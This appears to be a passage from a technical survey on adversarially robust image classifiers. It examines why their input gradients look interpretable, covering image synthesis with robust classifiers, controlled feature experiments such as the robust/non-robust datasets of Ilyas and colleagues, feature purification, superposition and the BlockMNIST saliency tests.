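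### Adding the same function to every class score

Adding any one function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities, loss and accuracy unchanged, but changes every score gradient by ∇ₓg. If g is the inner product of the image with a picture of a cat, that picture is added to the score gradient of every class, including "truck". The implied log-density of each image also changes by g(x).

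Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom to store the density. Srinivas and Fleuret use it to argue against saliency maps in their 2021 paper *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as showing that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The appearance of a score gradient therefore doesn't prove what the network relies on when it classifies.

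Adding g(x) to the class scores doesn't change the gradients of the log-probability, because log p(k | x) = z_k(x) − F(x) and both terms rise by g(x). The objection therefore doesn't apply to the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues displayed, or to the score differences that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared with Δx. It does apply to the alignment α of Etmann and colleagues and to the search by Kaur and colleagues, both of which used class scores.

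Bojan and colleagues argue that a robust classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in training depends on them. This can't be true of a function g added equally to every class's logit. The attack follows the loss gradient, which doesn't contain g, so adversarial training doesn't constrain g.

Ordinary gradient descent with weight decay tends to remove the shared function anyway. The last layer computes each score as z_k = ⟨w_k, h⟩ + b_k, where h is the vector of features from the previous layer. For one image, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_k is (p_k − 1)·h for the correct class and p_k·h for every other class. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so the loss gradient never changes the sum of the w_k, while weight decay shrinks it. Once this sum is zero, the scores add up to the same constant for every image. Each class's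 score gradient then equals the average of its differences from all the score gradients, so no shared function distorts it.

This protects the saliency maps but weakens the energy-based account. If the K scores always add up to zero, then

F(x) = −(1/K) · Σ log p(k | x).

The density implied by the classifier is then a function of its class probabilities alone. It is lowest where the network is undecided and grows with confidence. A robust CIFAR-10 network might give a photograph 65% confidence and a noise image 90%, with the remainder in each case spread evenly over the other nine classes. F would be 2.97 for the photograph and 4.06 for the noise, so the noise would have about three times the density. The joint training of Grathwohl and colleagues avoids this because the pushes from a negative sample add up to −1 instead of zero, and so change the shared part.

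An adversarially trained classifier is therefore at best a good model of how the classes differ. It doesn't separately model what makes an image look like a photograph. The predictions don't fully determine even the log-probability gradients, since a ripple of tiny height can have a steep slope, as in the one-pixel sine wave example.

### Generating images with one robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used robust classifiers to make images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), six months before the energy-based paper. They trained ResNet-50s with ℓ2 adversarial training and no generative objective. To make an image of class y, they drew a starting image from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of that class's training images. They then ran 60 PGD steps to lower the loss for label y, keeping the image within a set ℓ2 distance of the starting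 image.

The starting image looks like a blurry patchwork in the usual colours of the class. For 224 × 224 images, the researchers fitted the distribution to copies shrunk by a factor of four, then enlarged the samples they drew from it.

On CIFAR-10, the training budget was 0.5 and the search budget was 30. The search took sixty steps of length 0.5, so it could not exceed its budget. A change of length 30 alters a typical pixel value by 0.54, more than half the brightness range. On ImageNet, the training budget was 3 and the search budget was 40, which allows a typical pixel value to change by only 0.10. The ImageNet pictures therefore had to keep much more of their starting image. Doubling the training budget on CIFAR-10 to 1.0 gave almost the same results.

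The paper's randomly selected samples are varied and show recognisable objects. To measure their quality, Santurkar and colleagues used the Inception Score, which is high when a separate trained classifier assigns one label a high probability for each image and the labels vary across images. The table compares the robust classifier with two generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

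| Source of the images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN, then among the best image generators. Santurkar and colleagues caution against trusting this result because their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so a second classifier will tend to be confident about them even if they look odd. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is less vulnerable to this because it compares the average and spread of a network's internal features between generated and real images. The robust classifier had an FID of 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4, where lower is better. The classifier could generate objects from a thousand categories, but its images as a group were still easy to tell from photographs.

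The ImageNet classifier labelled only 45% of images correctly. Accurate classification is evidently not necessary for drawing recognisable objects.

Santurkar and colleagues used the same method for several editing tasks, and all the editing happened through changes to the pixels:

- To fill in a missing patch, they lowered the loss for the correct class and penalised changes outside the patch. When this failed, the result often still looked plausible but differed from the original.
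- To turn horses into zebras, apples into oranges or summer into winter, they trained a robust classifier on the two groups and followed its gradient from one to the other.
- To sharpen small images, they enlarged them and raised the score of the correct class within a small budget. Measured by average signal-to-noise ratio, this beat ordinary interpolation by 21.53 to 21.30 decibels, equivalent to about 5% less squared error.
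- To turn a rough sketch into a picture, they used the sketch as the starting image. They could also paint in stripes, grass or sky by raising a single internal feature instead of a class score.

A classifier trained with ℓ∞ attacks on photographs of horses and zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so following its gradient changed the scenery instead of the animal. The researchers blame the simple task, which a network can solve from the background alone. The edit was still visible and meaningful, but the gradient moved the image towards whatever separated the two groups of photographs.

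*MAGIC* (2022) shows that image synthesis doesn't need a very robust classifier. It uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small perturbation budget to keep its accuracy high, and makes images by following the classifier's gradients, guided by a mask. This result agrees with Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that small training budgets already give interpretable gradients. *MAGIC* also uses a GAN to narrow down the possible results, so its realism doesn't come from the classifier alone.

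### Robust gradients as a guide for other generators

A classifier that only knows how classes differ could still be useful next to a model that knows what images look like. Diffusion models offer such a division of labour. They generate an image by removing noise in many steps, and at each step they need the score of the data distribution for the current noisy image x. To generate a particular class y, we can split it into two parts:

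∇ₓ log p(x | y) = ∇ₓ log p(x) + ∇ₓ log p(y | x).

The diffusion model supplies the first part, and a classifier trained on noisy images supplies the second. The second part is the gradient of a log-probability, so adding the same function of the image to every class score doesn't change it.

Earlier work took this second part from a non-robust classifier. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced that classifier with an adversarially trained one that also receives the current stage of the process. With the same random seed and class label, they report more informative gradients and better images from the robust classifier. This comparison isolates the effect of the gradients better than synthesis from scratch does, because both classifiers guide the same diffusion model. It tests only whether the gradients point towards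 the right class, since the diffusion model is responsible for realism.

Bojan and colleagues use a classifier's gradient in a related way, to correct images generated by flow models, which turn noise into images by following a learned path. They train a small classifier to tell points on the model's own paths from points on paths traced backwards from real photographs, then use its gradient to move a generated image towards the photographic paths. On CIFAR-10, the FID fell from 4.34 without correction to 3.57 with one correction and 3.47 with five. A network trained directly to estimate the score of the data distribution did slightly better, at 3.45 with one correction.

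The classifier needed both adversarial training and an added noise term to produce a good enough gradient. Without adversarial training, its gradients were unstable, and further corrections helped inconsistently. The noise term adds noise to an image and trains the gradient to point back against it, as a denoiser learns to do. Without this term, the gradients were small, and further corrections brought no improvement. Part of the success therefore comes from training the gradient directly as a model of the data.

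Counterfactual editing uses robust networks even less directly. A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to assign it a different class. The usual method minimises the distance from the original image plus a multiple of the loss for the new class. If the distance is measured between pixel values, the result is often just an adversarial example.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* replaces pixel distance with differences between the internal activations of a robust network. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose outputs can be varied smoothly, to generate a path of images from the original to a real example of the new class. The method first makes this path as short as possible, as measured by those activations. It then lets the endpoint move, so that the edit can get closer to the original while keeping the new label. The paper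 reports better results than earlier methods on three image datasets.

The classifiers being explained here are standard networks, StyleGAN keeps the images realistic, and the robust network measures distance. The results therefore support the idea that robust features track visible differences, but they provide little evidence about whether a robust classifier could make such edits by itself.

### Climbing from noise to 90% confidence

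In the search from noise mentioned in the previous section, Salvatore and colleagues tested robust classifiers without a helpful starting image or a second model. They drew every pixel value of the starting image uniformly between 0 and 1, followed the gradient of the class's log-probability, and stopped once the network was more than 90% confident. They repeated this up to a million times for each class in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, which ranged from an ordinary one to some of the most robust on the RobustBench leaderboard.

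To describe how varied the resulting images are, they used the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

With three directions and variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, so the samples vary in about two directions. If all variances are equal, the ratio equals the number of directions. The earlier counts of about 3,060 directions for a standard network, 250 for the most robust networks and 10 for photographs are values of this ratio. On ImageNet, the ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs of one class.

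The few recognisable images came from the classes with the lowest ratios in the more robust networks. The table lists the four networks whose samples the paper shows side by side.

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples (participation ratio) |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 43.21% | None; the lowest ratio is 1,397, for dog |
| 60.04% | Dog (307), horse (289) |
| 71.07% | Horse (140), dog (133), deer (80) |

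In less robust networks, the score can reach 90% without the image containing anything a person would recognise. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the energy-based account, because if the classifier were a good model of the image distribution, raising its class probability from any starting point should lead to something like a photograph.

However, the participation ratio overstates the contrast with photographs. It describes the spread of the samples, which depends on where the search began. Uniform noise has equal variance in all directions and therefore a ratio of 3,072. In the networks with the highest ratios, the search moved only a very short distance before it stopped, so a ratio of 3,060 mostly reflects the original noise. The ratio does not measure the dimension of the set of all images to which a network assigns more than 90% probability. For every network, robust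 or not, that set has as many dimensions as there are pixel values, because the probability changes continuously and a small enough step in any direction keeps it above 90%.

Santurkar and colleagues start from images with the same covariance as real photographs of the class, so these images have a ratio of about 10 before the search begins. A standard network that became confident after a tiny step from them would also have a ratio near 10. Comparing networks with each other, as Salvatore and colleagues do, is fair because every search starts from the same noise, but comparing a network's ratio with that of photographs is much less fair.

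Other measurements don't depend on the size of the ratio. In natural images, the power at spatial frequency k falls roughly as 1/k², so large-scale variation is strong and fine detail is weak. Samples from standard networks have equal power at all frequencies, like white noise. Samples from robust networks have relatively less fine detail, but still don't match the natural pattern. The directions in which robust networks' samples vary most match those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

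### Why the two kinds of search disagree

The searches differ in several ways, and a small experiment by Grathwohl and colleagues helps separate these differences. They started from noise and raised the probability of "car" above 90% in three networks: a standard one, their jointly trained one, and an ℓ2 adversarially trained one with the 0.5 training budget that Santurkar and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

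| Search in robust networks | Training norm | Starting image | End of search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | ℓ2 | Drawn to match the class's mean and covariance | 60 steps | Recognisable objects |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | ℓ2 | Noise | 90% confidence | Some structure, but unrealistic |
| Salvatore and colleagues | ℓ∞ | Uniform noise | 90% confidence | Mostly noise, a few recognisable classes |

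The first two rows have the same training norm and, on CIFAR-10, the same training budget, so their results most likely differ because of the starting image, the stopping rule or both. The evidence covers only one class, and the researchers judged the pictures by eye.

Distance doesn't seem to be the reason. Salvatore and colleagues found an average squared distance of about 600, or a distance of about 24.5, in the networks where the search from noise had to go furthest. The search by Santurkar and colleagues could move up to 30 on CIFAR-10. Both searches could change an image almost completely.

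The starting image probably matters most in a gradient search, and the manifold theory suggests why. An off-manifold robust network barely reacts to most kinds of pixel noise, so its gradient has almost no component that would remove such noise. This makes a single gradient look clean, but it would also leave the noise in place when a search starts from noise. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.29 per pixel value, enough to hide a faint object. A starting image that matches the class's covariance already has natural proportions of broad patches and fine detail, so the gradient only needs to add outlines and parts.

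The jointly trained network supports this explanation. Its training included negative samples that began as uniform noise, so it had learned to give noise a low density. In the "car" test, it was the only one of the three networks to produce features of a car and properties of natural images. But starting from photographs isn't enough by itself. When Kaur and colleagues did this, their standard network still produced only grainy copies of the photographs.

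Robust networks are less confident than standard ones, so a stopping threshold of 90% is higher than the confidence a robust network gives most photographs, and often lower than the confidence a standard network gives them. The search failed to reach the threshold for two combinations of network and class, including the horse class in the network trained on 500 million samples. Using a fixed number of steps lets the search continue after the network is confident, which could strengthen the object but would not remove noise that the network ignores.

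The effect of the norm is the hardest to assess. Salvatore and colleagues trained all their robust networks against ℓ∞ attacks, and the failed horse and zebra edit also came from an ℓ∞ network. But Tsipras and colleagues obtained convincing images of other classes from ℓ∞ networks when they started from photographs. An ℓ∞ budget therefore doesn't prevent synthesis, although it may make the search from noise harder.

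None of these studies varied one factor at a time. A direct test would train two networks with the same architecture, one with ℓ2 attacks and one with ℓ∞ attacks, and run the image search on each from both kinds of starting image with both stopping rules. People who don't know which search produced each picture could then try to name the object. If the starting image matters most, its effect in each network should be larger than the effect of the training norm.

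### Recognisable images from standard networks

Standard classifiers can also produce pictures of their classes, but Santurkar and colleagues note that earlier researchers managed this only by adding assumptions about what images look like, either designed by hand or learned from data. Without these assumptions, gradient ascent on a standard classifier gives noise. Salvatore and colleagues found the same for a standard CLIP encoder. Images optimised to match "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did images optimised to match a string of random letters.

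Multi-scale optimisation is one of the simplest assumptions to add, and we can calculate its effect. Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, write the image as a sum of pictures at several resolutions, each enlarged to full size:

x = U₁a₁ + U₂a₂ + … + U_R a_R.

Here a₁ might be a single colour, a₂ a 2 × 2 picture and a_R the full grid of pixels, while U_r copies each value of a_r to every pixel in its block. The search adjusts all these pictures at once. If g is the ordinary pixel gradient, the gradient with respect to a_r is U_rᵀg, which adds up the entries of g within each block. One step of size η therefore changes the image by

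η · (U₁U₁ᵀ + U₂U₂ᵀ + … + U_R U_Rᵀ) · g.

Suppose a row of four pixels has the gradient (3, −1, 2, −2). The sum over all four is 2, the sums over the two pairs are 2 and 0, and the single pixels keep their values. Adding each pixel's values at the three scales gives (7, 3, 4, 0). The signs no longer alternate, and the step brightens the first three pixels, the leftmost one most, and leaves the last unchanged.

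Larger blocks make this effect much stronger. Suppose each entry of the gradient contains a common part of 0.05 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a single pixel, the noise is twenty times larger than the common part. Over a 32 × 32 block, the common parts add up to 51.2, while the standard deviation of the summed noise is only 32. The search can then follow a direction that noise hid in the individual pixels.

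The matrix in brackets is the same for every class and every network. It favours broad patches over fine detail, which brings the result closer to the frequency pattern of natural images, but it contains no information about dogs or trucks. If a multi-scale search produces a recognisable dog from a standard network, the shape of the dog must come from the network's own gradients. A standard gradient that looks like noise may therefore contain a good deal of class information, which the search can use once it suppresses the fine detail. In that case, one effect of adversarial training is to remove the noise that hides this information. Successful synthesis from a robust network then doesn't by itself show that the network has learned features that a standard one lacks.

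## Controlled experiments: which features robust networks use

Adversarial training could make gradients recognisable by changing which features of an image decide the class, or by removing clutter from the gradient without changing those features. Saliency maps can't show which of these happens. Experiments in which researchers control the features in the data give better evidence, and they suggest that both effects occur.

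### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The simplest controlled case comes from the same 2018 paper as the best-known gradient pictures. Tsipras and colleagues draw a label y of +1 or −1 with equal probability, then generate d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent and normally distributed, with mean ηy and variance 1.

Let d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses only this average is 99.87% accurate, compared with 95% for one that uses only the reliable feature.

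An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same attacker can't flip the sign of x₁, which is always +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. With these numbers, a classifier with error rate δ on unperturbed data has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% standard accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack.

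They also prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier gives the weak features no weight. The proof assumes a slightly larger η, at least 4/√d. A weight w on a weak feature adds wη to the average score for the correct label, but an attack of size ε subtracts wε. When ε is at least 2η, the weight therefore lowers the score under attack.

A linear classifier's score gradient is its list of weights. The table also includes the most accurate classifier possible on unperturbed data, which weights each feature by the evidence it gives about the label.

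| Classifier | Score gradient | Accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | (0, 0.0001, …, 0.0001) | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate on unperturbed data | (2.94, 0.06, …, 0.06) | 99.95% | 0.5% |
| Adversarially trained | (1, 0, …, 0) | 95% | 95% |

Under the mid-grey display rule, the adversarially trained classifier's gradient appears as one white pixel on a grey field, and the most accurate classifier's gradient looks nearly the same. But in the most accurate classifier, the weak features together contribute 18 to the average score for the correct label, while the reliable feature contributes less than 3. A gradient can therefore look clean even when the classifier depends mostly on the features whose entries appear faint.

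In this model, adversarial training changes which features the classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues found a further sign of this in their linear classifier for the digits 5 and 7. Ordinary training on only the few pixels that correlate best with the label produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training on all the pixels. But the model defines a reliable feature by its size relative to the attack, and doesn't explain why such a feature should look meaningful to a person.

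### Building datasets from a network's features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the same division in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. In the Gaussian model, an attack of 0.06 lowers this average from 0.9 to 0.84 for the reliable feature and from 0.03 to −0.03 for each weak one, so the weak features are useful but non-robust.

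Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to select them. They built a "robust" version of the CIFAR-10 training set as follows:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and treat the activations in its second-to-last layer as its features.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
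3. Change the pixels of the starting image in 1,000 gradient steps, so that its activations approach those of x.
4. Give the result the label y.

Features the robust network does not use should still come from the random starting image, so they should carry no information about y. As a control, the researchers built a "non-robust" dataset the same way from a standard network's activations. They then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial attacks and tested them on ordinary photographs.

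| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset became moderately robust even though its training included no attacks, and stronger attacks with up to 2,500 steps barely changed the result. It was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network, partly because the constructed images differ from ordinary photographs. At the smaller perturbation budget, its robust accuracy was 62.49% on new images constructed the same way, compared with about 48% on ordinary ones.

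Ilyas and colleagues describe the procedure as a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images don't merely encode the first network's weights. But the procedure used an already robust network to select the features. The experiment therefore shows that those features can make another network robust, but doesn't explain how a network learns them during adversarial training.

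The control is more relevant to the question about gradients. Images in the non-robust dataset look more like the random starting image than like the target, so most appear mislabeled. A new network trained on them still reached 87.68% accuracy. The pixel changes that carried the class information came from following a standard network's gradients.

### Learning from mislabelled images

A second experiment in the same paper shows this more directly. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class t, perturbed the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until a standard network classified it as t, and then labelled it t. A photo of a dog, for example, might still look like an ordinary dog to a person but have the label "truck". In one version of the dataset they chose t at random, and in another they always used the next class in the list.

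| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The lowest CIFAR-10 result, 43.7%, is the most informative. In that version, every training image is labeled as the class after the one it visibly shows, so the visible object perfectly predicts the wrong label. A network that learned only from the visible objects would label every cat as the next class and score close to zero on the ordinary test set. Only 16.2% of the trained network's answers matched the shifted labels.

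These perturbations are accumulated steps along a standard network's loss gradients, which look like noise. The new network learned to recognise real photographs from them, so the noise must contain features that occur in photographs and predict their class. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical commentary, concludes that such features can't just be a product of overfitting. It suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

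Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations from a robust network. When they labeled each image with the next class, the new network's accuracy fell to 5.8%, and 65.5% of its answers matched the shifted labels. It had learned to recognize the visible objects but give them the wrong labels. Small steps along a robust network's gradient evidently don't contain enough hidden class information to outweigh the object in the picture. This is good evidence that the two kinds of network respond to different features, and it doesn't depend on how gradients are displayed.

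### Replies to the feature account

Ilyas and colleagues discuss several replies to the paper in their final version. In one, Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbation may also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. When the targets are random, a new network could learn from this leakage, which he found accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage is a less plausible explanation when the label is always the next class, because the robust features in the original photograph then point much more strongly to the wrong answer.

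Goh also showed that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For example, the feature f = r + 1000n combines a robust feature r, equal to +1 or −1, with a pixel value n that is unrelated to the label and varies by about 0.001. This feature is useful because r is useful, and non-robust because an attacker can change f by 60 by moving n by 0.06. But the perturbation changes only n, so it contains no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the definition is too broad, but reply that no network could have learned to classify photographs from such perturbations.

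Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool the network they were made for but don't transfer to other networks, and a new network can't learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas and colleagues agree that vulnerability can also arise without useful features. The leftover initial weights that Melamed and colleagues studied are a likely source of such vulnerability. Two networks with different starting weights would have different leftovers, so perturbations that exploit them should not transfer.

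Transfer therefore gives a rough way to tell the two sources apart. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this if different networks pick up the same brittle features, though the evidence comes from only five architectures.

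### Turning the gradient towards the other class

Ilyas and colleagues also have a theory of the gradient itself. They consider two classes with normally distributed features, means of μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. The score gradient of the most accurate classifier is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. The most natural edit would instead follow μ, the line between the two class means. They prove that, for small ℓ2 budgets, adversarial training learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

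Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With no budget, λ is infinite and Σᵣ = Σ. As λ falls, Σᵣ becomes more like a multiple of the identity, and the gradient turns towards μ.

In an example with two independent features, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, and μ = (1, 0.1). The features are equally informative, since each mean is one standard deviation from zero. The standard gradient is (1, 10), because a change of 0.1 in the second feature is as much evidence as a change of 1 in the first. Its cosine with μ is 0.20. With λ = 10, the gradient becomes (0.84, 0.73) and the cosine rises to 0.82.

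In this example, the gradient looks more like a natural edit because the classifier relies less on the second feature. Changing the features here is the same as changing the picture. The result would also support Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, who compared robust gradients with the direction to another class. However, the general theorem establishes that the gradient improves only for the least favourable choice of class means. It also requires both classes to share one covariance matrix, and there is no reason to expect photographs of dogs and trucks to meet that condition.

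### Purifying features and packing them together

Adversarial training could also keep a network's features and make each of them cleaner, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose in *Feature Purification*. They argue that standard training learns the right patterns, but that each neuron also picks up small amounts of many other patterns, which they call dense mixtures, and that adversarial training removes these mixtures. They prove this for two-layer networks on certain classification tasks in which each image contains only a few patterns out of many, and illustrate it with experiments on CIFAR-10.

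We can see the effect in a single neuron. Suppose images consist of patterns m₁, m₂ and so on, all of length one and perpendicular to each other. A neuron that should detect m₁ has the weights

w = m₁ + 0.02 · (m₂ ± m₃ ± … ± m₁₀₀₀₁).

An ordinary image that contains m₁ and ten of the other patterns gives a response of 1, plus or minus about 0.06, so the mixture hardly affects the response. But the mixture has length 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, twice that of m₁, which gives w a length of √5. An attack of ℓ2 length 0.5 along w therefore lowers the response by 0.5 × √5 = 1.12, which cancels the signal. If we remove the mixture from w, an attack of the same length along w lowers the response by only 0.5.

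The neuron's input gradient is w, and 80% of its squared length comes from the mixture. The gradient would look like noise with a faint trace of m₁ if displayed as an image. Without the mixture, it would show only m₁. In this account, a standard network already detects the pattern a person would recognise, and adversarial training makes that pattern visible in the gradient. This fits the multi-scale searches in the previous section, which look for class information in standard gradients by suppressing fine detail.

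*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes vulnerability to a related cause. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The smallest case packs three features into two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an inner product of −0.5, so measuring feature 1 gives

z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.5z₃,

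where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the strengths of the features. If images rarely contain more than one feature, the overlap does little harm. An attacker who can change each strength by 0.3 can change this measurement by 0.6, twice as much as without overlap.

The effect grows quickly with the number of features. If 10,000 features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, any two overlap by about 0.025 on average. Changing every feature by 0.001 in the worst direction then changes the measurement of any one feature by about 0.25. The gradient of that measurement also includes a little of every other feature, so it would look cluttered for the same reason as the neuron with the dense mixture.

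The two accounts differ on what a network loses by removing the clutter. With purification, it loses nothing when the mixture serves no purpose. With superposition, overlap in a crowded layer makes room for more features, so a network that reduces the overlap must represent fewer features or find more dimensions. Superposition would therefore help to explain why robust networks classify unperturbed images less accurately and why larger networks are easier to make robust. The Gaussian model also predicts lower accuracy, so the accuracy gap doesn't distinguish between them.

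### Do the brightest pixels matter most?

People often read a saliency map as a ranking, in which the pixels with the largest gradients matter most to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this reading with a method they call DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's score.
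2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set the other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each dataset and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

If the new networks reach 70% accuracy with the top pixels and 55% with the bottom ones, DiffROAR is +15 points. A random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining is necessary because an existing network was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing, and might fail on them for that reason alone.

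Shah and colleagues applied the test to four datasets. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. For simpler networks, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers, but the gradients did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks scored considerably higher than standard ones on all four datasets, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. On the house numbers, with k at 10%, the difference was roughly 10 to 30 points. The results also held for the gradient of the loss.

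DiffROAR increased with the training budget on every dataset. In a similar test by Gong and colleagues, however, the weakest robustness training gave the most informative maps. Their measure removes pixels instead of keeping them, and they used a different dataset. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

The test could favour robust networks because setting pixels to zero leaves the outline of the mask visible. If robust gradients follow the edge of a bird, the remaining pixels form the shape of a bird, and a new network could recognise that shape whatever the pixel values. The mask for the bottom pixels can also reveal the shape as a gap, so the subtraction may remove part of this advantage. Shah and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody knows which features a network trained on real photographs has learned.

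### Digits whose position is known

To get around this, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. Which block goes on top is random.

Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions. Both therefore classified the images by the digit alone. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the patch, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

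So the gradients changed here even though the networks used the same part of the image. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to "feature leakage", in which the gradient for one image also shows where informative features appear in other images. A standard network responds to digit strokes in both blocks because the digit could be in either. To test this, they put the digit in the top block of every image, and the standard networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit.

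They also prove that leakage can occur in a simpler dataset. Each input has several blocks, and the label appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. The other blocks contain only weak noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose loss gradient is equally large in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. They prove only that such a classifier exists, but experiments with a hidden layer of 10,000 units gave the same pattern.

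With ten single-number blocks and no noise, we can work out why a strong attack removes the leakage. An input might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the 1 marks the class. A classifier can add up the first five numbers. Its score is then +1 or −1, and its gradient is 1 in all five places. Shah and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, which lets an attacker change this sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, enough to flip its sign.

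A robust classifier can instead ignore any number between −0.35 and 0.35 before adding. The attack can then no longer change the sum through the four zeros, and it can only lower the 1 to 0.65, which is still large enough to be included. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the 1. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in their adversarially trained networks, whose gradients highlighted the one informative number in each input.

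The threshold removes sensitivity to strokes that are not there. "Using a feature" can mean relying on it to classify an ordinary image, or being sensitive to it when the image is perturbed. On ordinary BlockMNIST images, both networks use the same digit. On perturbed images, faint strokes in the patch could mislead the standard network but not the robust one. The standard network's gradient correctly shows this sensitivity, but it is a poor guide to why the network classified the image as it did.

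The example also predicts that a small budget may not be enough to remove leakage from the gradient. Below 0.2, an attacker can't flip the sum of the five numbers, so a network can resist every attack and still have leakage. This limit falls as the object has more possible positions, which may be one reason small budgets already help on photographs, where an object can appear almost anywhere.

### A digit with a letter added

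Srinivas and colleagues used a similar design to test their idea that robust gradients follow the signal and not the distractor. They added an uninformative letter "A" to MNIST digits, put noise on either the digit or the letter, measured how robust the network was to each, and took the ratio of the two measurements.

A standard ResNet-18 was already more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 showed a much larger relative difference, and its input gradients also looked meaningful. The test measures the network's output directly, so the result doesn't depend on how gradients are displayed. It supports the idea that adversarial training separates the signal from the distractor more strongly, but it also shows that standard training achieves part of this separation.

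### From planted features to photographs

Datasets like these are useful for disproving general claims, because one clear counterexample is enough. BlockMNIST shows that a pixel can have a large gradient even if the network didn't rely on it, and that leakage can produce misleading gradients. It can't show how much of the noise in an ImageNet gradient comes from leakage, since leftover initial weights, dense mixtures and useful brittle features could also contribute.

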